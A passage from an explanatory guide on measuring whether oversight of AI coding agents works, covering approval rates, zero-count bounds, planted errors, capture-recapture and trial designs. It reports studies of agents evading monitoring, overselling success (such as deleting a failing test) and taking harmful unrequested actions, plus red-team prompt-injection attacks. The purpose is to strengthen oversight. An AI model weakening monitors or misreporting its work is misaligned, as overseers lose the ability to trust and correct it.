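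This is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of oversight. When Anthropic had its Claude model classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had already received enough help. Few of these interruptions look like someone stopping a dangerous action. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start, so the figures may reflect who keeps using the product as well as how people change.

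The 93 and 97 percent figures cover only the requests that users still see, so the growth of automatic approval also affects them. By August, 25 percent of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and any command in those sessions ran without a request for approval.

### Units, definitions and denominators

Misbehaviour by agents is harder to count than approvals, because someone has to decide what qualifies. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an attempt by Transluce, an organization that studies AI systems, to measure two kinds of misbehaviour in real coding sessions. An agent engages in *monitor evasion* when it weakens monitoring or review without permission, and in *overselling* when it gives a misleading account of its success, for example by saying it has converted a set of tests after deleting one it failed to convert.

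A language model judged each session against written criteria. In a public collection called SWE-chat, it found severe monitor evasion in 1.9 percent of 4,990 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 percent of 4,788. In Transluce's own sessions, the same judge and criteria gave rates of 0.0 percent of 3,671 for evasion and 0.1 percent of 3,627 for overselling. The figure of "about 2 percent" is therefore the rate for one collection, not for coding agents in general.

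Cases counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences. Zhang and her colleagues designed the criteria especially to avoid false positives in this category. That makes each reported case more credible, but a strict judge may also miss real cases, so the true rates could be higher.

The size of a rate also depends on the unit counted. Zhang's rates are per session, while Anthropic's false-positive rate is per tool call. If a typical session had 200 calls and each severe session contained one act of evasion, 1.9 percent of sessions would be about one call in 10,000. Both rates would be accurate, so a developer could report the smaller one and a critic the larger.

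Rates are hardest to interpret when they are calculated only from cases that a monitor flagged. In its August post, Anthropic compared manually approved and auto-mode sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded them for harm and found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto-mode sessions. Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode had the lower rate of harm across all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. The flagged sessions would then include 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have more of them despite its lower rate. To compare the modes, readers need the total number of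 sessions and the share flagged in each.

### What a count of zero allows

Deployment reports often record no harm, but the true rate of harm could still be above zero. The *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit on that rate at 95 percent confidence. If each of *n* actions independently has probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the formula to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided that *n* was above 30.

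If none of 10,000 actions was harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions is 0.03 percent. A company whose agents take a million actions a day could therefore have as many as 300 harmful ones daily despite that record. The upper limit is much higher for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false admissions among 20 components, for which the exact upper limit is 13.9 percent.

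A reported rate of 0% may have been rounded down. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule does not establish that no events occurred. Zhang published a denominator, so a reader can work out that 0.0 percent of 3,671 sessions means either none or one, since two would round to 0.1 percent.

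The observations also have to be independent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attacks ten times each on Claude models running in auto mode. The attacks planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4 percent on the success rate. But an attack that fails once will probably fail again, so ten attempts at one attack provide much less information than ten different attacks. If the repeats added nothing, the sample size would be 72 and the limit about 4 percent. Even that limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested, which their designers had optimised against an older model.

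Above all, the rule assumes that someone would have noticed every event. Suppose Larkfield's engineers notice only one harmful deletion in five. Seeing none in 10,000 requests gives an upper limit of 3 / (10,000 × 0.2), or 0.15 percent, which is five times the limit if they noticed every deletion. If they have no idea what share they would notice, seeing none sets no useful limit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Even if no harmful deletions occurred, safeguards other than the oversight mechanism may have prevented them.

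### Plant errors to measure detection

The most direct way to measure what share of events people notice is to plant some and count how many they catch. Larkfield could insert 50 dangerous requests among the ordinary ones, with the commands disabled so that an approval does no damage. If reviewers refused 30, their detection rate would be 60 percent, with an interval of 46 to 72 percent. Suppose they also refused 300 real dangerous requests that month. If the real requests were about as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were about 500 in total and reviewers missed about 200.

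Anthropic reports a large test of this kind. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of them (89 percent). Testers refused about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

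This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97 percent approval rate, because everyone who approved the planted command made a mistake. The sample is large enough to put the testers' detection rate between about 12 and 16 percent, but the rate may differ for ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than someone protecting a company's database. But they knew that the vendor was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful.

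Planted errors must resemble real ones. Airport security has long faced this problem, because many countries require systems that project images of guns, bombs or knives onto X-rays of passengers' luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that the resulting images sometimes look unrealistic. If screeners learn to recognise the artificial images, their scores will overstate how well they find real weapons.

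The test can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting extra targets would help. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and only one in ten ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted it.

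If Larkfield planted dangerous deletions every day and told reviewers when they had missed one, the reviewers would probably get better at spotting deletions, which could be a good reason to do it. But the detection rate would come from reviewers who expected such requests, and might not apply to a company that planted none, or to a different kind of danger such as leaking a password. Anthropic's test largely avoided this problem by planting a single command per session. Real dangerous commands are probably rarer than that, though, so ordinary users may be even less alert to them.

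### Compare two incomplete lists

A company that cannot plant errors may still be able to estimate how many it missed if it has two separate records of errors. The method is called *capture-recapture*, after the way biologists count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose Larkfield's automated monitor flagged 40 harmful deletions last year, staff reported 20, and 16 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 16 of the 20 that staff found, or 80 percent. If it also caught 80 percent of all harmful deletions, there were 50 in total (40 ÷ 0.8). The two lists together contain 44 different deletions (40 + 20 − 16), which leaves about 6 that nobody recorded.

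*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses an equivalent formula to estimate unreported deaths. The formula multiplies the number of events found only in one source by the number found only in the other, then divides by the number found in both. For Larkfield, 24 × 4 / 16 again gives 6.

The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that an event on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. If Larkfield's staff write reports mainly after the monitor alerts them, the lists will overlap heavily even when both miss many deletions, and the estimate will be too low. If staff don't report what the monitor has already flagged, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. The Bohol study found that two of its official sources were highly interdependent, so it combined them and compared the result with church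 records.

Anthropic's planted-command test shows how badly dependence can distort the estimate, because the true total is known. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both caught 137 and neither caught 110. Someone who knew only about the commands that at least one of them caught would estimate that both missed 800 × 6 / 137, or about 35, which is less than a third of the actual 110. Commands that testers missed were more likely than the others to get past the classifier, perhaps because some commands looked less dangerous.

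No such check is available in an ordinary deployment. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study, cites the warning that researchers cannot directly test the method's assumptions. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can partly assess whether any two are related.

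*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) applied capture-recapture to AI agents. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions while repeatedly shutting down parts of the logging system, so that real records went missing, and kept a separate ledger of the true number of actions. The 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. He had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of problems with their integrity. If those count as failures, the result no longer meets the standard he had set in advance.

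The accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the choice of sources. The successful estimates compared activity logs with the final state of the system, such as which records had changed and which messages the agent had sent. With only the activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. In separate simulations, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more records of actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19 percent of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so an auditor looking only at the estimate would have had no warning. Theodoro concludes that the assumptions should be checked in the design of the logging system, including which actions each log can record and what could cause several logs to lose records of the same actions.

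## Judge a before-and-after comparison within one deployment

A study needs a comparison to show whether an oversight mechanism prevented failures, because even a perfect count of failures can't show that. Within a single deployment, the easiest comparison to get is between the periods before and after the mechanism started. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) reports such a comparison in enough detail for a reader to redo the analysis.

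Deng studied DunCrew, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and does tasks such as writing software, searching the web and preparing documents. One program labels each of the agent's steps X for exploring (such as reading a file), E for executing (changing something), P for planning or V for verifying. A second program, Governor, checks the sequence after each step and, if it matches a rule, adds a short corrective message to the language model's next input. After twelve exploratory steps in a row, for example, Governor adds an instruction to stop and try a completely different approach. The agent can ignore these messages, because Governor never blocks an action. Governor targets unproductive rather than dangerous behaviour, but a safety monitor would be just as hard to evaluate with a before-and-after comparison within one deployment.

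Governor went live on 31 March 2026. In the four days before that, the agent succeeded at 88.1 percent of 101 tasks. In the four days from 31 March, it succeeded at 94.3 percent of 246 tasks. It also used 44 percent fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes), with the average per task falling from 275,000 to 154,000.

### Rebuild the table

Turning the percentages back into counts reveals how few failures the result depends on.

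| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before (27–30 March) | 89 | 12 | 101 |
| After (31 March–3 April) | 232 | 14 | 246 |

The 26 failures match the total Deng gives elsewhere. If the earlier failure rate had continued, about 29 of the later tasks would have failed, so the improvement is roughly 15 fewer failures.

The success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is

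√(0.881 × 0.119/101 + 0.943 × 0.057/246) = 0.035

or 3.5 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1 to +13 points. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight decline to a large improvement.

A chi-square test measures how far the four counts depart from what one would expect if both periods had the same underlying success rate. Here it gives

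347 × (89 × 14 − 12 × 232)² / (101 × 246 × 321 × 26) = 3.96

which is just above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The Yates correction, an adjustment for small tables, reduces the difference inside the brackets by half the number of tasks before squaring it. The result is then 3.12, which is below the threshold.

The corrected figure is especially relevant because Governor uses the same test to adjust its own rules. By default, it runs a Yates-corrected test on each rule after every 50 tasks, and a result has to exceed 3.84 to count as evidence that the rule's messages help or hurt. The headline result is 3.12 after correction, so by that standard it isn't evidence that Governor helps. Many statisticians consider the Yates correction too cautious, but the evidence of an improvement is weak with or without it, and the difference between 3.96 and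 3.12 shouldn't change anyone's opinion of Governor. The uncorrected result passes the test even though the interval includes zero because only the test assumes a single success rate for both periods when estimating the effect of chance.

The evidence may be weaker still, because these calculations treat the 347 tasks as independent. DunCrew keeps a memory from one task to the next, and a user may resubmit a job that failed. If six of the twelve early failures were attempts at one impossible job, counting that job once would leave 7 failures in 96 tasks, a success rate of 92.7 percent, and most of the improvement would disappear.

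A reader should also check that a paper's other figures are consistent. Deng gives an average length of 8.7 steps for all 347 tasks, but 22.2 and 14.0 for the two periods. An overall average can't be lower than the averages of both its parts. Deng also reports that the rule against long exploration fired in 146 tasks, yet only 143 of the 347 contain even three exploratory steps in a row. Perhaps Deng counted steps in two different ways. The success figures are consistent with each other, but the claim that tasks became 37 percent shorter isn't safe to rely on.

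### What else changed

Even if the improvement is real, something other than Governor may have caused it. The agent handled about 25 tasks a day before 31 March and 62 a day afterwards, so people were evidently using it differently. Suppose Governor has no effect, and the agent succeeds at 98 percent of routine tasks and 78 percent of difficult ones. If half of the first 101 tasks were routine, and the second period had another 101 tasks in the same mixture plus 145 routine ones, the expected totals would be 89 successes in the first period and 231 in the second. The actual totals were 89 and 232. The fall in token use is also consistent with a shift toward routine tasks, since they presumably use fewer tokens.

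The user may also have changed, as Deng acknowledges. Anyone who works with an agent for eight days is likely to learn which jobs it handles badly and how to word a request.

Governor changed too. Deng lists revisions from a first version to a fourth. The rule against long exploration fired after 8 steps at first and after 12 later, and another rule, which fired when tasks reached 12 steps, was switched off. If these revisions took place between 31 March and 3 April, the 94.3 percent is an average over several versions, and the final one has not been tested on a fresh set of tasks. The rules came from an analysis of 92 earlier tasks. If those tasks are among the 101 in the "before" group, Deng designed Governor around the failures that serve as its baseline. Some of those failures may have been bad luck that would not have recurred, so results could have improved even if Governor had no effect.

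Deng took one helpful precaution by freezing the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that its language model receives with every task. The last edit was on 24 March, and nobody changed the prompt, the tool definitions or the stored instructions for particular kinds of work during the eight days. This rules out better instructions as an explanation for better results. But the freeze did not cover the language model, a preview version of Alibaba's Qwen that runs on Alibaba's servers, so Alibaba could have updated it without Deng knowing.

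Deng acknowledges most of this, stating that the comparison was not randomised and that shifts in tasks, users or the system could account for some of the gains. But the abstract and conclusion still credit Governor with the gains.

### Why tasks with warnings succeeded more often

Deng also divides the 246 later tasks by whether Governor sent a message.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Average steps |
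|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one rule fired | 186 | 7 | 96.4% | 16.3 |
| No rule fired | 46 | 7 | 86.8% | 5.6 |

The tasks that received messages did better than both the tasks without messages and the earlier period, but this proves very little about whether the messages helped. Deng observes that failures in the group without messages came in the first few steps, before any rule could apply. For example, a rule that requires twelve exploratory steps can't fire in a task that fails at the fourth. A task had to run for a while to receive a message, and tasks that got that far were already more likely to succeed, so the table could have looked exactly the same even if Governor's messages had been blank.

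Epidemiologists call this *immortal-time bias*. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* describes the classic example, a cancer treatment that starts some time after diagnosis. Patients who die while waiting for it count as untreated, so the treated patients seem to live longer even if the treatment is useless.

Deng calls the rule against long exploration the most valuable, but the 98.6 percent success rate of tasks in which it fired does not show that it helped. The rule that fired at 12 steps had a success rate of 100 percent, in 43 tasks, yet Deng judged it a mistake and disabled it after finding that tasks longer than 15 steps succeeded 97.4 percent of the time.

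The bias can also make a mechanism look harmful. Deng applied the same four letters to 2,000 public transcripts of SWE-agent, a different coding agent, trying to fix real software bugs. Here the *failures* took longer, averaging 30.1 steps against 16.0 for successes. A blank message sent after 20 steps would have gone mostly to tasks that were about to fail.

The transcripts that Deng presents as validation support only part of the argument. In failed attempts, the longest run of exploration averaged 11.0 steps, compared with 4.8 in successful ones, and the agent was about half as likely to run a test straight after an edit. These patterns resemble the ones that Governor's rules detect. But Governor was not running, so the transcripts provide no evidence that its messages would have prevented any of the failures. The pattern also differs somewhat in DunCrew, where tasks with three exploratory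 steps in a row succeeded slightly more often than average.

The underlying mistake is sorting cases by information that emerges only after they have started, which *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against. Deng makes it again in a "controlled comparison" of Reflexion, the agent's built-in error-recovery routine, with and without Governor. The success rate is 89.6 percent with Reflexion alone and 94.3 percent with both. The first figure apparently covers only tasks in which a tool had failed. The second equals the rate for all 246 later tasks, so it seems to include tasks in which nothing went wrong.

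One remedy is *landmark analysis*. As *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* explains, researchers choose a point in time, exclude every case that ended before it, and compare the rest. For instance, they could compare success before and after 31 March among tasks that reached step 12. The result depends on the landmark chosen, and the method excludes every task that failed before it. Deleting the early steps from the record would not be enough. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* concludes that excluding the immortal period from follow-up does not fully remove the bias, because the groups would still differ in who had survived to enter them.

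Governor's rules are fixed calculations on a sequence of letters, so Deng could make a better comparison by applying them to the 101 earlier sequences and finding the step at which each rule would first have fired. That would give a group of earlier tasks that had lasted as long and shown the same behavior but received no message. It would also show how many of the 12 early failures Governor had any chance of preventing. If ten of them ended before a rule could have fired, Governor cannot be the main reason the failure rate fell.

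The overall comparison between 88.1 and 94.3 percent does not have this bias, because it includes every task in both periods. Its weaknesses are that there were few failures and that other things also changed between the periods. A better design could have addressed both.

### Interrupted time series

Several stronger designs are available to an organization with only one deployment. The table shows how each might have worked for Governor.

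| Design | What Deng could have done |
|---|---|
| Interrupted time series | Record the daily success rate for several weeks before and after the start |
| Staggered rollout | Give Governor to different users at different times, in random order |
| Shadow running | Log the messages that Governor would have sent, without sending them |
| Cut-off comparison | Compare tasks just above and just below a rule's threshold |
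| Random assignment by task | Toss a coin before each task to decide whether Governor runs |

An *interrupted time series* uses many measurements over time in place of two averages. Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call it arguably the "next best" approach when a randomised trial is impossible. The analyst fits one line to the measurements before the change and another to those after it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, describe the method step by step, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020) published a corrigendum with a more accurate equation:

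*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*T* + β₂*X*ₜ + β₃(*T* − *T*₀)*X*ₜ

*Y*ₜ is the outcome at time *T*, *T*₀ is when the mechanism starts, and *X*ₜ is 0 before *T*₀ and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level of the outcome, β₁ is the trend before the mechanism starts, β₂ is any sudden jump at *T*₀, and β₃ is any change in the trend after *T*₀.

Suppose the agent's success rate had been rising by 1.5 points a day anyway, from 86 percent on the first day to 96.5 percent on the eighth. It would average 88.25 percent over the first four days and 94.25 percent over the last four, almost exactly what Deng found. Someone comparing only the two averages would attribute the 6-point difference to Governor. Fitting the equation would give β₁ as 1.5 and both β₂ and β₃ as zero, which means that Governor had no effect. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* calls this ability to separate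 an effect from an existing trend a major strength of the design.

Deng's data are too thin for this design. With about 25 tasks a day, chance alone would typically move the daily success rate by 6 or 7 percentage points, and four such days cannot establish a trend. The design's main drawback is the wait, because someone has to collect weeks of data before turning on a mechanism they believe in. The mechanism also needs a clear starting date and should not change much afterwards. Lopez Bernal and colleagues add that analysts should decide beforehand what kind of change they expect, such as an immediate jump or a gradual improvement, but often don't. Analysts who decide after seeing the data can pick whichever kind fits best.

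The design cannot separate the mechanism's effect from that of another event on the same day. If Alibaba had updated its model on 31 March, any resulting improvement would have appeared in β₂. Tasks can also interfere with each other, so that what happens in one affects another. An agent with a memory will tend to have runs of good and bad days, and an analysis that ignores this will usually make the result look more certain than it is. If Governor's benefits built up in the agent's memory, they would appear gradually, in β₃, and look much like the effect of a user slowly learning.

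### Staggered rollout and shadow running

A mechanism can usually start at different times for different people. In early 2025 Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes as they write them. It displays green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it. AI Consult is an AI system that oversees people, but the same design would work for a monitor that oversees an AI agent.

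Penda gave the program to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares the two halves over 39,849 patient visits. Both groups worked in the same clinics during the same weeks, so a flu outbreak or a drug shortage would have affected both. This rules out most of the alternative explanations for the Governor study's results. Physicians who did not know which group a visit came from rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the program.

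Korom and colleagues also handled revisions more carefully than Deng. Penda spent the first month adjusting the alert thresholds and making the program faster, and Korom and colleagues analysed this "induction period" separately from the main study. But during the main study, Penda coached the clinicians who had the program and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The results measure the combined effect of the program and the coaching, so a clinic that installed only the program might see less benefit.

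A staggered rollout leaves some people without the mechanism for a while, which is easier to justify when the organization could not have trained everyone at once anyway. The design also needs many separate people or teams, so it was possible with Penda's 106 clinicians but would not be with an agent that has a single user. Clinicians with the program may pass on what they learn to colleagues without it, and this interference usually makes the effect look smaller. Korom and colleagues excluded 1,166 visits in which the patient saw clinicians from both groups, but they could not prevent clinicians in different groups from talking to each other.

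*Shadow running* means running a monitor silently and recording what it would have done. Penda did this for the clinicians without AI Consult, so it had a log of the alerts they would have received. Researchers could then compare visits that produced a red alert with visits that would have produced one. This solves the problem with Deng's comparison of tasks with and without messages, as long as the comparison starts at the first alert. That alert may have changed what the clinician did next and therefore which later alerts appeared.

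Penda learned from the shadow log that, in the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer red-flagged problems unresolved than clinicians who didn't. It responded by starting the coaching. Without the log, Penda might have credited the alerts with corrections that clinicians would have made anyway.

On its own, shadow running can show only what a monitor would have flagged. To learn what the monitor's interventions achieve, researchers also need a group in which it intervenes. Shadow running would add almost nothing to Governor's computing costs, because checking the rules requires no additional use of a language model. It may be unacceptable for a monitor of dangerous actions, however. If Larkfield's monitor silently recorded that an agent was about to delete a client's database, the engineers could hardly allow the deletion just to collect data.

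### Comparing cases at a cut-off

Some monitors give every case a score and intervene only above a fixed threshold. A case that scores just above the threshold is almost the same as one that scores just below it, but the monitor intervenes only in the first. Comparing such cases, a method called *regression discontinuity*, comes close to a randomised experiment without withholding the mechanism from anyone who would normally get it.

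Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied it to a dataset of 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored comments for threats and incitement to violence. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, and it deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the users who posted them. An ordinary experiment would have left harmful comments in place, and malicious users might have exploited the experiment.

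Deletion did not depend only on the threshold. Facebook deleted some comments below it after users reported them, and other systems protected some comments above it. The researchers therefore divided the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the probability of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold makes deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduces later violations by 0.06 per user, the effect of deletion is 0.06 / 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations per user. In the study, among users with no recent violations, deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12 per user, compared with an average of 0.23 for users just below the threshold.

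The answer applies only to borderline cases. Deleting an explicit death threat might have a larger or smaller effect, which this method cannot measure. The method also compares deleting a comment with hiding it, because comments just below the upper threshold were already hidden. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that deletion could have a larger effect when compared with doing nothing.

The researchers were partly studying interference. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, deleting one comment also reduced violations by other people in the thread. If the researchers had treated every comment as a separate case, a deletion could have improved the behaviour of users in the comparison group. Instead, they took the first comment near the threshold in each thread and counted what happened afterwards.

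The design needs a very large number of cases, since only those near the line are useful. The one-week estimate above used data from about 162,000 users. Governor's 246 tasks would be far too few. Its main rule would also be unsuitable, since an agent that stops exploring after 11 steps may have stopped because it found what it needed, which makes it not comparable with one that takes a twelfth.

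### Random assignment by task

The most direct solution is to choose at random which tasks get the mechanism. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, did this with messages much like Governor's. Both are founders of a company that develops the software they used to deliver the messages. They used a benchmark rather than a live deployment, so they could rerun each task from a clean start. They took 14 tasks for which they had designed messages and ran each twice under five conditions, in random order.

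| Condition | Successes in 28 attempts |
|---|---|
| No message | 11 |
| Specific corrective messages | 17 |
| Generic messages at the same moments | 10 |
| General instruction to verify the work | 11 |
| General instruction to reconsider the solution | 12 |

The third condition helps show whether an agent does better simply because something interrupted it at the right moment. Neither Deng's comparison nor randomizing between Governor and no intervention could rule that out. Here the generic interruptions did not help, so the content of Governor's messages probably did.

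The specific messages beat the generic ones by 25 points, with an interval of 7 to 46. As with Governor, two methods gave different results on significance. The interval excludes zero, but the main test gave a p-value of 0.061, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. Agarwal and Jain report both figures "rather than selecting the more favorable one". They also treat the 14 tasks, not the 28 attempts, as the independent observations. They look separately at attempts in which a message fired, but only to study how the messages work.

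Even this experiment has a small before-and-after problem. The AI provider's usage limits disrupted the second round, and Agarwal and Jain replaced the affected attempts with later ones. In that round, 25 of the 30 attempts with no message were originals, while every attempt with specific messages was a later replacement. Because the model ran on the provider's servers, Agarwal and Jain could not verify that it had stayed the same, and a change could have affected the comparison between specific messages and no message. The comparison between specific and generic messages is safer because all the attempts with generic messages were replacements too.

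In a live deployment each task normally happens only once, so the operator randomly assigns tasks to two groups instead of repeating each task under both conditions. To test Governor this way with an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 88.1 to 94.3 percent, Deng would have needed about 330 tasks in each group, or less than two weeks of tasks at 62 a day. Deng could also have waited until a rule first fired in a task and then sent the message at random half the time. Every task in both groups would then have lasted long enough to trigger a rule, which would have removed the survival bias.

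Operators may refuse to randomise whether a safety check runs, because withholding it could destroy a client's data, whereas withholding a corrective message wastes some tokens. They might still randomise between two versions of the check. Occasionally an accident creates a usable comparison, as a scoring fault did in Allegheny County.

Interference is worst when assignment is by task. If Governor helps the agent to finish a task and store useful notes, a later task without Governor can use those notes, and the measured effect will be too small. Giving each group of tasks a separate memory would stop the agent from sharing notes between them, but the user would still remember tasks from both groups. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of AI Consult at Penda's clinics that had the same problem.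 A clinician who used the program for one patient would remember its advice with the next, so the trial randomised 103 clinicians rather than thousands of patients. The earlier study supports that decision. During that study, the share of visits in which the program initially raised a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts, which suggests that they had learned to avoid triggering them.

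When few people are randomised, the groups are less likely to match. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the program and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the program, with an interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The uneven spread of the groups across clinics probably explains much of this reversal. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the program group and 9 percent of those in the other group.

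The program had reduced errors in clinicians' notes, but the trial did not detect a reduction in treatment failures, though it could not rule out a modest benefit. Simulations after the trial indicated that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients. Trials of mechanisms that guard against rare disasters have the same difficulty. Larkfield would need about 15,000 requests in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 8 damaging deletions per 10,000 requests. At 40,000 requests every six months, the trial would take about four and a half months, and half the requests would run without review during that time.

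## Trace how the mechanism produced the outcome

Deployment reports often credit an oversight mechanism with preventing harm in one particular case. Even a well-run trial gives only an average effect, so checking such a claim requires an investigator to reconstruct the event by process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) stresses that this begins with description. The investigator has to establish what the situation was at each moment to explain how one moment led to the next.

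Suppose Larkfield's agent is clearing out a client's old databases, and at 14:02 it starts preparing to delete one called Bookings. Larkfield's software alerts a reviewer as soon as the agent starts preparing a deletion, and it blocks the deletion unless the reviewer approves. While the reviewer studies the case, the agent checks whether any program still uses the database. The reviewer rejects the deletion. By 14:10 the agent is working on something else and Bookings is intact. Larkfield's draft report credits the reviewer with saving it.

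But the agent may have abandoned the deletion before the refusal arrived, perhaps because its own checks found a program that still used Bookings. It would have run the same checks without a reviewer, so in that case review made no difference. For simplicity, assume that no other safeguard, such as a lock on the database, would have prevented the deletion.

### What each explanation predicts

As with the difficulty of a case, an investigator should write down what each explanation predicts before opening the records.

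| Record | If the reviewer stopped it | If the agent abandoned it first |
|---|---|---|
| Alert log | The reviewer opened the alert before the agent dropped the plan | The reviewer could have opened it at any time, or never |
| Agent's transcript | The agent was still preparing the deletion when the refusal arrived | The agent had already dropped the plan |
| Execution log | Possibly a deletion command that the software blocked | No deletion command |
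| Agent's closing message to the client | Probably gives the refusal as the reason | Probably gives the result of a check as the reason |
| Database log | No deletion | No deletion |

Both explanations predict that the Bookings database would survive, so its survival is no reason to prefer either. A report that claims a rescue needs other evidence of the cause.

Comparing timestamps requires care because the alert log and the transcript may come from different machines. If their clocks can differ by five seconds, and the refusal apparently arrived two seconds before the agent dropped the plan, you can't tell from the timestamps which came first.

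### Four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of test in 1997. Collier uses a version adapted from Andrew Bennett, which classifies the tests by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation. He illustrates them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about a missing racehorse and the murder of its trainer.

A *straw-in-the-wind* test makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. In the story, the stable dog did nothing on the night the horse disappeared, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the dog knew whoever took it. At Larkfield, a similar clue might be that this reviewer refuses more requests than most colleagues do. Several such clues can add up to substantial evidence.

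An explanation that fails a *hoop* test is ruled out. If the reviewer stopped the deletion, he must have opened the alert before the agent dropped the plan. If he opened it at 14:09 and the agent dropped the plan at 14:06, his review can't explain the outcome. Passing the test is much less informative, since the agent may have dropped the plan on its own while he was reading the alert.

Passing a *smoking-gun* test strongly supports an explanation, but failing it weakens the explanation only slightly. Suppose the execution log shows that the agent issued a deletion command at 14:07 and the software blocked it because the reviewer had refused the deletion at 14:05. The agent had clearly not abandoned the plan. If the log contains no such command, the reviewer may still have stopped the deletion, because an agent will often not issue a command after receiving a refusal.

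A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. The transcript could provide one if the same clock recorded when the refusal arrived and when the plan ended. Collier, citing Bennett, notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science, though a combination of tests may achieve the same result. Investigators of AI systems may find such tests more often, because software can record every step in order.

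Even this test doesn't show whether the agent would have dropped the plan without the refusal. Suppose the refusal arrived at 14:05 and the agent dropped the plan a second later. The refusal ended the plan, but the agent's own checks might have ended it anyway at 14:06. To find out, the investigator could look for a program that was still using Bookings, or run the agent again from 14:05 without the refusal.

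Collier warns against treating the four categories as rigid. One of Holmes's suspects is a timid man, and the murder was savage. If timid men never commit savage murders, he fails a hoop test and is innocent, but if they rarely do, his timidity is only straw-in-the-wind evidence. Larkfield's transcript would likewise lose most of its value as evidence if its timestamps came from two unreliable clocks.

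### The tests as likelihood ratios

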